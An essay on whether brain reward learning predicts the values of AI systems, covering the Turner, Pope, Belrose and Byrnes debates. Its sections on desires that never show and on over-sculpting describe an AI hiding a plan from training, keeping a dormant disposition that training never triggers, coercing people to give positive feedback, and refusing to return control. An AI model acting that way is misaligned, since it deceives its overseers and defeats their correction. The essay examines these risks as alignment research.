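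A rat that stored only a single value for the lever could not have done this. Suppose the salty water is worth −1 to a rat with enough sodium and +1 to one without. After training, the lever's value is close to −1, and it should still be there when the depleted rat next sees the lever. The first taste would then produce an error of 1 − (−1) = 2, which at the learning rate used for the monkey would raise the value to 0. A second taste would raise it to 0.5. The rat should therefore have avoided the lever at first and started to approach it only over several trials. A general increase in excitability would not explain the result either, because multiplying a negative value by a positive number leaves it negative.

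*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* stresses that the rats in such experiments could not taste salt in the new state until after the crucial test. It also describes older studies in which rats short of sodium drank a bitter or sour liquid without salt, because they had earlier tasted that flavor mixed with salt. The effect therefore isn't specific to levers.

Bodily state also changes the reward from salt. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the activity of rats' dopamine neurons normally falls below its resting level when the animals taste a salty solution. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this using a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state. In a simple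 version, reward is how much that distance shrinks. If the ideal sodium level is 100 and a mouthful adds 10, a rat at 100 ends up 10 away from the ideal and gets a reward of −10. A rat at 80 goes from 20 away to 10 away and gets +10.

So the rats had apparently learned from the lever that salt was coming, and their brains worked out its value on the spot from their need for sodium. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes proposes a mechanism that could do this. In his theory, the learning part of the brain turns each thought into a "scorecard", a standard set of predictions that inborn circuits combine with other information, such as the state of the body. A prediction of salt would count as bad when sodium is plentiful and good when it is scarce. Alternatively, the rats may be able to imagine the taste and react to it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation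 is right, but either way, innate drives not only train an animal's preferences but can also reverse the value of something it has already learned.

A finished language model has nothing quite like this. If its developers edited the reward model after training, the language model would behave as before until they trained it again.

Salt may also be an unusual case. Sodium is essential and often scarce in the wild, so natural selection would have favored a special appetite for it. According to the dopamine study, no other food is known to act as either a reward or a punishment depending on the body's needs. Milder shifts are common. Water, for example, is more pleasant when one is thirsty, and warmth is more pleasant when one is cold. Nobody has shown that a drive can reverse a person's loyalty to a friend in the way that sodium need reverses the response to salt. Inborn circuits can directly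 use signals from the tongue's salt receptors, but they have no comparable receptor for friendship.

### What genes can't point to

Turner described this difficulty in a 2022 essay, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, because the sensor is in the same place in everyone, but not one that responds to "my friend", because a newborn has no such concept. When the child later acquires it, the concept depends on whom she has met. The neurons that represent it therefore differ from one brain to another, and a genome fixed at conception can't specify which ones they will be.

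Byrnes makes the same point about vision. Mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. A mouse's visual cortex may or may not learn to represent that pattern, and the mouse's genes couldn't specify in advance which neurons would do so. The escape circuit therefore uses the superior colliculus, a largely inborn visual area in the brainstem that can detect simple features such as motion and looming shapes. Byrnes therefore disagrees that having two visual systems is a clumsy accident of evolution.

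Genes therefore have to rely on cues that an inborn circuit can recognize. These cues spread because, in ancestral conditions, they usually picked out the right thing. Filial imprinting is a clear example. A newly hatched gosling needs to follow its mother, but its genes don't specify what she in particular looks like, so it learns to follow a conspicuous moving object that it sees soon after hatching. In a nest, that object is nearly always the mother. When Konrad Lorenz hatched greylag geese himself in the 1930s, they followed him instead.

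Later work on chicks separated the inborn cue from what the birds learned. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues found that chicks raised in the dark tended to approach a stuffed hen rather than an artificial object such as a red box. The preference depended on the hen's head and neck, and other animals with similar features also attracted the chicks. Damage to a small region of the forebrain impaired the chicks' ability to learn which object to follow but left the preference for hen-like shapes intact. The crude inborn cue gets a chick to look at roughly the right kind of thing, and the chick then learns to follow one individual.

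Human infants may acquire more complicated concepts through a chain of such cues. A computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) started with a detector for one object setting another in motion, but no concept of hands or gaze. The object causing the motion was usually a hand, so the model learned to recognize hands from these events. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so the model then used hands to learn to tell where a person was looking. This shows that the method can work in a computer, though not that infants use it.

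Such a chain explains how a child could come to recognize a friend, but not how the friend comes to matter to her. Byrnes attributes that to circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction from whatever the learning part of the brain is representing at the time. For example, he thinks laughter starts as a reaction to slight danger in an otherwise safe situation. When a baby laughs at being tickled, the assessor for laughter strengthens its connections to the patterns in her cortex that tend to come before the laugh. Years later, a joke about a teacher can make her laugh, although no inborn circuit could recognize a teacher or a joke.

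The same arrangement could attach warmth or shame to concepts that didn't exist when the relevant genes evolved. Asterisk describes someone who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, although his hypothalamus has no representation of scientists. The essay also says that the details of the theory are far from validated and that testing them would probably require very large brain-mapping projects. The access problem is better established than this solution to it. People do feel ashamed in front of colleagues, so inborn circuits must somehow influence feelings about learned concepts, but they may do so in some other way.

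AI developers don't know which weights represent "honesty" either, but they can ask a person or another model to judge whether an answer is honest and reward it accordingly. A genome had no judge that understood the concept. Because the judge can be fooled, developers may still end up rewarding a crude cue, such as whether an answer sounds honest.

### Does a learner come to want reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that rewards can shape what people and AI systems want without making them want reward. For example, when someone goes out for pizza with friends, the first bite triggers a reward, and the brain then strengthens some of the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see them". Hardly any of these thoughts were about reward. The person becomes more likely to go out for pizza with friends, but need not come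 to want the reward itself.

The mathematics of the simplest kind of reinforcement learning is consistent with this. After an action, the training program changes each weight w by

η × r × ∂ln P(action)/∂w

where η is the learning rate and the last term measures how a change in w would affect the probability of the action. The reward r only determines how large the change is, and whether it makes the action more or less likely. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. A robot that acts because it sees rubbish and one that acts because it expects a reward will do the same thing and receive the same score. Turner asks why anyone would single out the second motive. If the robot always worked in a blue room, it might equally have come to care about blue walls. He originally wrote that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, but corrected this a few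 months later, because it isn't true of these methods in general. He now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and shapes the network in the process.

Turner argues that textbook proofs that a learner will end up getting as much reward as possible depend on conditions that don't hold in the real world. The proofs typically require the learner to try every action in every situation again and again, and anything that did so outside a simulation would soon destroy itself.

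The main objection to Turner's argument is that it covers only learners that don't plan. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" methods, which strengthen or weaken actions without predicting their results. Seth Herd, who studied dopamine as a cognitive neuroscientist, argues in *When is reward ever the optimization target* that this limit leaves out people, who make important decisions by imagining what each option would lead to and choosing the one that looks best. He expects any highly capable AI to do the same. The pseudonymous writer gwern has also argued, against Turner, that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of learning methods.

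Herd admits that people don't look like reward maximizers. Some die to save others, and many say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of perfect experiences. He thinks people do pursue reward, but badly. On his view, a man refuses the machine because he pictures his family's grief so vividly that it outweighs decades of predicted pleasure, and someone cleverer and more careful would be more likely to enter. Turner would expect the man to refuse because he cares about his family. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know whether he would still refuse after long reflection if the machine also made him forget his family and they never found out he had entered it.

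A planner can judge an imagined future by the reward it would bring later or by how appealing it seems now, so planning alone doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose someone offers a woman a pill that would make counting pebbles intensely rewarding. She would take it if she chose whatever would bring the most reward later, but decline if she went by her present reaction, because a life spent counting pebbles seems dreary to her now. Most people would probably decline. The salt experiment seems to show the second kind of judgement too, since the rats valued the lever according to their need at that moment. *Two notions of a goal*, a 2025 reply to Turner, separates the states that an agent aims for from the measure of success that shapes those aims. The two are easy to confuse in people, because people keep learning as they act and so both operate at once.

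In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure, unless they needed the calories. He expects intelligent learners to care somewhat about reward, but more about other things.

He has also become less confident in his claims about AI. Part of his original argument was that a learner can't be rewarded for thinking about reward before it knows what reward is. Children, for example, form strong attachments to their friends and hobbies long before they hear of dopamine. But language models have read about reward in pre-training. In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, he accepts that a model could start reinforcement learning with thoughts about getting a high score, and that training could strengthen them. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably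 prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, unless someone sets out to make one.

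## Whether human learning is the closer comparison

The same reward equation can describe both a monkey learning to expect juice and a program learning to play a game. Resemblances like this led Quintin Pope to argue in 2022 that people trying to predict an AI's goals should study how individual humans acquire theirs, and give very little weight to how natural selection shaped the species. The case for using the brain's reward system as a guide to AI starts from this premise, which critics have disputed on several grounds.

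### Pope's reasons

Pope argues that natural selection shaped the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, which then combined with a person's experiences to shape her values. Someone who knew exactly how her brain learned, what it rewarded and what had happened to her would learn nothing more about her values from finding out that natural selection had built her brain. An AI developer also chooses a learning method, a reward and some data, and wants to know what values will result. Pope thinks the obvious place to look is how a person's rewards and experiences led to her values, rather than how genetic fitness did.

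Pope also thinks the mechanism of human learning is closer to that of AI training. Unlike natural selection, gradient descent and within-lifetime learning both act directly on the circuits that do the thinking, and both adjust an enormous number of parameters. Experience with neural networks suggests that the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns, so Pope prefers to compare large systems with each other.

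Human learning also offers more evidence than human evolution does. The human species evolved once, in surroundings that nobody can observe any more, but billions of people are acquiring values today, and researchers can watch them and run experiments. Pope answers the objection that human brains are only a tiny sample of possible minds by arguing that a single evolutionary history is a smaller sample.

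Because people share so much inborn circuitry, though, these billions of cases are not independent, and a standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this could matter. If any two of n cases have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With eight billion people and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to ten. Ten is still more than one, so Pope's point survives, but the advantage could be much smaller than the head count suggests. People are more useful for studying the things in which they differ, such as what happens to someone's values when she finds the company of dogs a little more rewarding than her sister does. They say much less about what a learner with very different reward circuits would come to want.

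Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting how learned goals relate to training. He gave evolution about 4%, and the other 36% to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and experiments on neural networks. He later added that he had shifted quite a lot of weight towards the experiments after learning more about deep learning. So even he treats the human comparison as far better evidence than the evolutionary one, but not as the best available.

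Pope also doesn't claim that people end up wanting whatever their brains reward. Most people would not press a button that gave them the greatest reward their brains could register but killed a member of their family. Pope counts this as a gap between training objective and learned goal, and he welcomes it. He claims that the relationship between the two is predictable. For example, someone who grew up with dogs and loved them probably won't want a future without dogs, and he doubts that giving her a lot of power would change that.

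### Developers as the reward system

In 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, who led research on the inner workings of models at the non-profit EleutherAI, extended the comparison in the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct at about 1%.

Their argument depends on developers being able to change a network more directly than parents can change a child. Parents can praise a child, punish her and set an example, but they can't see which connections in her brain store her habit of lying, let alone weaken them. Brain scanners pick up coarse traces such as blood flow, and electrodes reach only a minute fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Developers can read every weight in a network and compute which way to move each one to improve its training score.

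The child's own reward circuits are better placed than her parents to shape her. They act inside her brain and change its connections whenever something good or bad happens, which Belrose regards as a crude version of what gradient descent does. This is the basis for the essay's line, "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." The argument is that if reward circuits simple enough for a genome to specify can give people empathy and parental love, developers ought to do at least as well with their far more sophisticated reward models.

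Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied that he had no idea what this line would mean for a brain-like AI, and wasn't quite sure what it meant for language models either. Belrose answered that it just means developers update the AI's circuitry directly. On that reading, the line is true of nearly all current training, but it describes only where the changes happen. The circuits that make fentanyl rewarding also update the brain directly. Whether the result is good depends on what is rewarded, and the comparison with the brain can't show that developers will reward the right things.

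### Two meanings of "white box"

Belrose and Pope call neural networks "white boxes" and brains "black boxes", and much of the argument that followed was about what these terms mean. Belrose uses "white box" to mean that developers can read and change all of a network's internals. Byrnes takes it to mean that somebody understands how the network works.

In an exchange with Belrose, Byrnes compared a trained model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. He also described a suitcase full of money in a dumpster, which a passer-by could take with almost no effort but doesn't know is there. Belrose said that running gradient descent on a network takes almost no resources, and that she considered this sufficient for good-enough alignment. She said that, given a trillion weights, she could retrain the network to do many different things without first working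 out how it did the old ones. Byrnes thought that being easy to mould had little to do with being a white box. He pointed out that a sealed box can have many knobs on the outside, and that an old-fashioned thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, though anyone can understand it after a 30-second explanation.

| Object | Can people cheaply change what it does? | Can people explain why it does it? |
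|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a broken dial | No | Yes |
| Large program without documentation | Only with a lot of work | Only with a lot of work |
| Language model | Yes, if they can score the result | Mostly not |
| Human brain | Only crudely | Mostly not |

Byrnes eventually proposed that everyone drop both terms and agree on two facts. The first is that developers can view all of a language model's weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. The second is that a satisfying explanation of why a model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas an aircraft's designers could soon explain why it tended to pitch left. One reader thought researchers would probably have good tools for such questions in less than a decade.

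Pope thought Soares had fallen into the same confusion. After skimming the essay, Soares (2023) wrote in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and knowing what goes on in them. He added that research into how networks think will probably show how to make them more capable before it shows how to make them safe, so somebody would have to refrain from using the capability results until the safety results were available. Pope answered that the essay's argument had almost nothing to do with explaining networks. He said that optimizing a system from the inside gives better control than optimizing it from the outside, even for someone who has no idea how the system works.

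Access does let developers remove much bad behaviour that nobody understands, provided it shows up in training and gets a low score. It doesn't help them choose between two goals that score the same, such as seeking doors and seeking red things in the maze. With access alone, they have to think of adding blue doors to the training, whereas if they understood the network, they could look inside and see which goal it had.

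The brain gives Belrose some support here. Inborn reward circuits can't interpret the concepts in the cortex, yet they somehow get people to love their children, so understanding those concepts can't be strictly necessary to instill a goal. But for the same reason, the brain is no evidence that access reliably prevents goals from diverging in new surroundings, as the taste for ice cream shows.

People still understand little about how AI systems work. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that something very complex is going on inside these systems that people can neither fully explain nor predict. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, gives a well-known example from 2025. xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long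 as they were well substantiated. Grok then began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he had adjusted the instructions without success and complained that the problem lay deeper.

This is an imperfect test of Belrose's claim, because xAI was changing Grok's instructions rather than its weights. It is some evidence against her weaker claim that developers who could only write prompts would still be better placed than people trying to influence other people, since an employee given the same instruction would probably not have started speaking as Hitler.

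### Adult preferences and inborn drives

Belrose and Pope emphasize that human reward circuits are simple. Byrnes objects that developers aren't copying those circuits. A reward model trained on adult annotators' choices between a chatbot's answers approximates what adults prefer. Byrnes uses humour as an example. In his theory, the inborn drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and signalling pathways in the hypothalamus. An adult's sense of humour develops from that drive over decades and includes puns, satire and jokes about her boss. A reward model trained on her ratings might capture her sense of humour fairly well, but it would have almost nothing in common with the drive.

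Byrnes also says that knowing the inborn drives are simple doesn't help if nobody knows what they are. He guesses that the ones related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, which nobody has written. A reader replied that simple drives should still be easier to find, since researchers who can experiment freely on AI systems need less trial and error to find something short.

Belrose and Pope could give up the link to inborn drives and argue instead that adult preferences make a good reward, and Byrnes says he might agree. An adult's judgement of whether an answer is kind is closer to what developers want than a signal from the hypothalamus is. But Belrose and Pope could then no longer cite human development as evidence. It shows that simple inborn rewards, acting over a whole childhood, can produce a caring adult, and no child has grown up with a reward system that already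 contained an adult's opinions.

Pope himself gave a reason to care about this difference in a 2023 interview on AXRP, where he compared two ways of reproducing a painting. A photograph matches every pixel better than a second painter could, but it has no brushstrokes and doesn't smell of paint. Pope argued that if nobody is sure which features matter, it is safer to repeat the process that made the original, and he wanted AI systems to form values by the same process as people. By that standard, a reward model fitted to adult preferences is closer to the photograph. It should do well on whatever the annotators noticed, but it could miss something about human values that nobody thought to ask them about.

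### Prediction and wanting

In the same interview, Pope described brains and language models as surprisingly alike. He said both get most of their abilities from predicting their input, which is sights and sounds for brains and text for models, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct those abilities. He pointed to a paper that applied human preferences throughout pre-training instead of adding them at the end. This seemed to him even more like the brain, since it would be absurd for an animal's reward circuits to switch on only after childhood.

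Byrnes thinks that, despite the resemblance, brains and language models differ greatly in how prediction becomes action. A base model that expects the next word to be "Paris" outputs "Paris". A woman listening to a friend with a Glasgow accent may accurately predict how the next word will sound, but this doesn't move her own tongue and lips. To imitate him, she has to find the right movements, and she will do so only if she wants to because imitating people has been rewarding for her in the past, directly or indirectly. Brains therefore keep expectations separate from desires, a division Byrnes doesn't see in language models.

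Belrose denied that the division in brains is clean, since beliefs and desires get mixed up all the time, and said she didn't see why any of this mattered for safety. The reader who had defended the search for simple drives supported her with human examples. Under extreme stress, police officers sometimes shoot a suspect who has already surrendered, because they had fixed on the possibility of shooting, and drivers sometimes steer straight into the obstacle they are staring at. These people seem to act out a prediction of something they badly wanted to avoid. Byrnes answered that finding one component in both systems shows little, because safety depends on the whole algorithm.

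On safety, Belrose seems to concede a point that supports her own case. A person who is kind only to get something may stop when kindness no longer works. A model that writes kindly because it predicts kind text has no such motive, but it will write cruelly just as readily when it predicts cruel text.

An AI that copies a person's way of thinking may not share that person's loyalties. Soares imagines an AI trained to reproduce the thoughts of the mathematician John von Neumann. Such an AI might well notice that it was not human, that it could calculate far faster than any human, and that a group of strangers was trying to use it. It might then ask what it wanted for itself. The real von Neumann, who had human motives, could have reached quite different conclusions through the same habits of thought. This argument assumes that the AI would have motives of its own, separate from the ones it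 copied. A pure predictor may have none, and reinforcement learning is more likely to produce them.

### Learning that doesn't stop

When someone spends ten minutes on a hard scientific problem, what she works out in the first five changes the connections in her brain, and she needs those changes for the next five. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a problem. Byrnes bases two objections to "AI is easy to control" on this difference. Both concern a future AI that learns as brains do.

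The essay claims that developers control everything an AI senses. But Byrnes can have an idea about string theory while lying in bed staring into space, and nobody could have prevented it by controlling what he saw. The essay also claims that developers can reset an AI's memory between experiments, so that the results stay valid. But an AI that keeps learning changes slightly whenever it reads something new, which leaves the earlier results open to question.

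Belrose answered that developers can include the learning in their tests by letting the AI learn for a while in various surroundings and seeing what happens to it. She said continual learning is known to be less stable, but the instability damages abilities as well as good behaviour. A critic would have to show that it damages behaviour much more, and in ways that testing would miss. Someone else said that even learning how much AI might transform the world had not changed the way he brushed his teeth. If researchers had observed him for a year with full access to his mind, he argued, reading a newspaper would not make their predictions about him worthless.

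Byrnes accepted that reading one newspaper would probably do no harm, but he was thinking of years of learning. If people could order copies of any adult from a catalogue, he expects they would mostly order capable generalists, because no catalogue could list someone who already knew about zoning in rural Florida, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness. The copies would have to learn on the job and, like the founder of a company, would never finish learning. If AI systems work this way, each will gradually move into its own specialised area, and a standard test before release will cover none of those areas very well.

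Belrose's proposal works for a week of learning, and may work for a month. But testing what five years of work will do to a system takes five years, unless the system runs much faster than the world it is learning about. Developers could keep checking the system during those years, much as a person's friends often notice when he changes, but that would be supervision rather than the cheap, repeatable experiment the essay proposed.

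### Desires that never show

The essay's boldest claim, by Belrose and Pope, is that if an AI secretly planned to kill people, gradient descent would detect the plan and make it less likely, because the circuits that hold it could be doing something useful instead.

Byrnes replied that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. A participant in the discussion of Pope's 2022 argument had described such a case, in which a gay man grows up among people hostile to him. After a few terrible reactions, he presents himself as heterosexual and waits until he can afford to leave. Years of punishment change his behavior but not his desires. Byrnes suspects that brains differ from language models in this respect because brains adjust desires mainly through reward prediction errors, a much cruder tool than gradient descent.

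Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to remove secret desires, and how Byrnes knew that it never did. This is a good reply to the example. The man's neighbours are trying to get rid of his desire, but they are working from outside, like the parents. His reward circuits aren't working against the desire and may well be its source. The example does show that a penalty for visible behaviour can teach concealment, and developers mostly score visible behaviour too.

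How thoroughly gradient descent would remove a hidden plan depends on what the plan does during training. If a weight has no effect on any output in training, ∂L/∂w is zero and the basic update leaves the weight unchanged. Many developers also shrink all weights slightly at every step. If each step shrinks them by one part in 100,000, an idle weight would lose about 63% of its size over 100,000 steps, but only about 1% over a later stage of 1,000 steps. Training might put the weight to another use in the meantime, which is what Belrose and Pope have in mind. That is most likely when spare weights are scarce and the plan needs many of its own.

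An AI would probably need few extra abilities to plot. It would have to plan ahead and understand people, and developers reward both for good reasons. Only the part that turned these abilities to a different end would be surplus. A network that spent part of every answer plotting would be wasting effort, and training should reduce that. But a disposition to behave differently in some situation that never comes up in training would take almost no effort, so gradient descent would do little to remove it.

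### A reward that its makers can revise

A commenter raised another objection to Pope's comparison, noting that human reward circuits come ready-made, whereas AI developers have to search for a reward function that works, and that search looks more like evolution.

Pope answered that they have many ways to get one. They can train a reward model on human judgements, train directly on the judgements, or start from a language model that already knows a lot about people. He also doubted that the details need to be exactly right. Strengthening the circuits that reward someone for playing with dogs would produce a person who likes dogs a bit more, not one who wants to fill the universe with tiny molecular dog faces. People born blind lack every inborn reward that depends on sight, but they still grow up with recognizably human values.

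These are all small changes to, or gaps in, an otherwise intact system. They suggest that a reward function close to the human one would produce values close to human values. They don't show how close an AI's reward function is to the human one, and a score for passing software tests doesn't seem very close.

Developers, like breeders, can revise what they reward when they dislike the result. But each time they keep the version that looks best, they also select for faults that their tests don't catch. They can learn little about this from childhood, because parents can't change what a child finds pleasant if she grows up vain.

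### Whether it all depends on language models

Byrnes's main complaint about "AI is easy to control" was that it reasons from the properties of current language models without saying so. If the most powerful future AI is trained in much the same way, he finds much of the essay's optimism plausible, along with some of the pessimistic accounts. If it works more like a brain, he considers the essay's evidence worthless. He asked Belrose and Pope to state clearly and repeatedly that they would disavow the essay in that case. They would then need a new argument, but would not have to concede that such an AI was hard to control. He was worried about researchers who were already building other kinds of AI and reading the essay as reassurance.

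Belrose denied that the argument depended on language models. She thinks it holds wherever developers align a system by optimizing its internals directly, and fails only where they have to rely on something like carrots and sticks. As far as she could tell, it would also hold for Byrnes's brain-like AI, because developers could optimize that system's internals directly.

The growth of reinforcement learning has made the disagreement more pressing. In 2023 Byrnes could still describe it as fine-tuning, with most of a model's inclinations coming from pre-training. By Lambert's count it took only about 5% of the processor time for DeepSeek R1, but developers have scaled it up greatly since then. As that share rises, more of a model's behavior comes from what earned it reward in the past, which is how Byrnes says human behavior arises.

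The signal also gets coarser. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, whereas a passed software test makes a whole chain of steps more likely, including any that were useless or dishonest. Gradient descent still adjusts every weight, so Belrose's condition is literally met. But the signal behind those adjustments is now a reward, much like the burst of dopamine that follows a drop of juice.

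Continual learning has changed less. Developers still usually freeze the weights before release, and they can still copy a model, reset it and test it again, so several of the advantages the essay describes remain. In 2023, Byrnes described how they might be lost. In his scenario, someone decides, perhaps correctly, that language models are fairly safe, then tries to make them more powerful by adding open-ended reinforcement learning in the real world, without thinking to ask whether the reasons for believing them safe still apply.

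## How reliably innate reward produces its values

Even if AI training resembles the way a brain learns from reward, that is good news only if the brain's reward system reliably produces good values. Optimists think it does, because nearly everyone seems to love their children and empathize with their friends, even though genes could not have specified who those friends would be.

### The argument and its strong version

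Turner and Pope made a modest version of this argument in 2022. Some people do come to care about a sister or a forest, so the question of how that happens must have an answer, while many questions about theoretical agents may not. One reader added that he often wants to ask whether a human would fit a given theory of intelligent agents. People could deceive one another far more than they do, so a theory that makes constant deception look inevitable has probably left something out.

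This argument doesn't require human values to be especially reliable, because differences between people also show what the process depends on. *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer Noosphere89, goes much further. It calls the values that the innate reward system gives people "ridiculously reliable", and lists empathy for friends, parental instincts and the wish for revenge. The genome contains little information about values, and the brain learns by simple rules, yet almost everyone ends up with these. Noosphere89 considers the system's failures, such as obesity, surprisingly mild, and expects a failing AI to do nothing worse than mess up a kitchen. The essay concludes that such evidence could lower the chance of an AI killing even one person by 5 to 15 orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred thousand to a quadrillion) or more.

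Readers objected to the essay's confidence. One complained that it had more "silly zeros" than Yudkowsky's predictions of doom, and looser arguments. Another thought that arguments as unclear as the current ones might justify an estimate of extinction risk as low as 10% or as high as 90%, but nothing more extreme. Noosphere89 admitted to overconfidence and added a note to the title withdrawing support for this version, but continued to endorse parts of the argument. The argument is still worth testing because it attaches numbers to an idea that people usually leave vague.

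Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that genes have been aligning brains for about 540 million years. He compares genes to humans who depend on a superintelligent AI, because genes are far slower and less informed than the brains they build and depend on. If an early animal's brain had happened to treat swimming towards large creatures with sharp teeth as a reward, the animal would have got better at it until a predator ate it.

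Ackley and Littman simulated this process in 1991. Each simulated creature had one network that chose its movements and learned during its life, and another that scored its situation. Its genes fixed the second network's weights for life. In the first generations, most of these scoring networks rewarded behaviour such as running into predators or obstacles. Selection gradually improved them, and the creatures then learned useful behaviour quickly.

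Miller himself is cautious, because the animals alive today descend from the few whose reward systems worked, after quadrillions of failures that AI developers can't repeat. Byrnes replied that evolution solves every problem by vast trial and error, including problems that an engineer would find easy, so the number of failures isn't evidence of difficulty. That seems right, but Miller's point about survivors still limits the optimistic argument. We don't see the reward systems that failed, so living animals show that reliable ones are possible, but not that a newly designed one is likely to be reliable.

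### What the reward system's target is

How often the reward system hits its target depends on what the target is. If it is the reward signal itself, the system nearly always misses, since most people would refuse to press Pope's button, which would give them enormous pleasure but kill a relative. Turner calls this inner misalignment with the brain's own reward circuitry. He adds that it has happened billions of times, in slightly different circumstances each time, so human evolution isn't the only known case of inner misalignment.

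Few people regret missing this target. Pope pointed out that inner misalignment is the only process known to have produced human values, so researchers should ask how to cause the right kind of misalignment. A critic replied that a gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire a second, but nobody should expect the second bullet to hit the first. Turner answered that neither he nor Pope wanted to rerun evolution and hope for the best. They wanted a theory of how rewards become values, detailed enough to show which parts of the process an AI developer would have to reproduce. Until someone has that theory, human decency is better evidence that the process can produce good values than that it would do so again.

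The same critic doubted that the reward signal had ever been a target. Selection kept reward circuits because of what animals did in response to them, and did not require the animals to maximize reward. On this view, a circuit's objective is whatever behaviour it tends to produce. Turner described a crude circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue. A child who gets sugar only from lollipops will come to like lollipops, and one who gets it only from chocolate will come to like chocolate. Turner thinks the circuit's objective is its own activation, which neither child pursues. By the critic's definition, neither child can fail to acquire the objective, so even a perfect record would be no evidence that innate reward produces its values reliably.

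Motives that closely match the reward signal could also be dangerous. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that continued learning tends to fit an AI's motives to its reward function too well. If the function included human feedback, for example, the AI might kidnap people's families to force them to give positive feedback. The essay mentions that developers could stop adjusting the AI's desires at some point, but they would have to know when to stop.

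A more natural target is what the drives seem to be for. One optimist proposed this standard. The system works well by it, since people still want food, sex and one another's cooperation. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, asked why evolution had not aligned people to fitness itself, or at least to better stand-ins for it. He thought this was probably too hard. The lesson might then be to lower one's aim until the target is easy enough. Dai added that evolution could try millions or billions of times, with little chance that a failure would cause a global catastrophe.

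The optimist agreed that fitness is hard to learn to value, because most of the feedback on it comes after death. Food, love and revenge bring frequent feedback within a lifetime, so an agent built by evolution should expect to have values that are easy to learn. Dai's counterexample was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wants humanity not to waste the resources of distant galaxies, though nobody gets frequent rewards for that. The optimist replied that people needed thousands of years of culture to develop such concerns, but developers can train an AI to imitate the human thinking that leads to them.

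Dai's suggestion weakens the inference from humans to AI even if people do reliably acquire the values that evolution ended up targeting. A student who chooses the easiest questions in an exam will get good marks, but those marks are a poor guide to how she would do on questions someone else chose. Some of what developers want is easy to train, because an AI can get feedback on its politeness or its code thousands of times a day. But it can't get repeated feedback on whether it would hand back control of a country, because developers can't let it take one over as a test.

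### The human record

If we judge innate drives by whether they produce the values they seem to be for, psychopathy is the most direct evidence about empathy. Psychologists use the term for a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and an inability to love, often behind a normal manner. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies with 11,497 participants and estimated that 4.5% of adults have it. The estimate fell to 1.2% when they used only studies based on the Hare checklist, which trained raters fill in after an interview.

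| Samples | Estimated share with psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
| Assessed with the Hare checklist | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Assessed in other ways | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6 to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5 to 5.9% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0 to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Staff of certain organizations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |

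Results from individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, partly because psychopathy seems to be an extreme form of ordinary personality, so researchers have to choose where it begins. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, tried six definitions on 682 people and found low rates with all of them. Even the checklist's 1.2% is about one person in 80, and a carmaker would have to recall cars whose brakes failed that often.

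A lack of empathy explains only part of the harm people do. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. In one analysis that Sanz-García and colleagues cite, only 27.8% of homicide offenders reached the checklist's usual threshold for psychopathy. Many of the others presumably had friends they cared about. Revenge, which is on Noosphere89's list of reliable values, is also an old motive for murder. When a man kills his brother's killer, his reward system may have instilled the values it usually does. A developer would not want an AI to acquire a desire for revenge, however reliably the process instilled it.

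Parental care also depends on circumstances. In 2022, American child protection agencies confirmed that about 559,000 children had been abused or neglected, or seven to eight in every 1,000, and in most cases a parent was responsible. Among the Ayoreo, infanticide followed 38% of the births that Bugos and McCarthy recorded. The parents may well have felt the usual attachment to the baby, or been about to form it, when hardship outweighed it.

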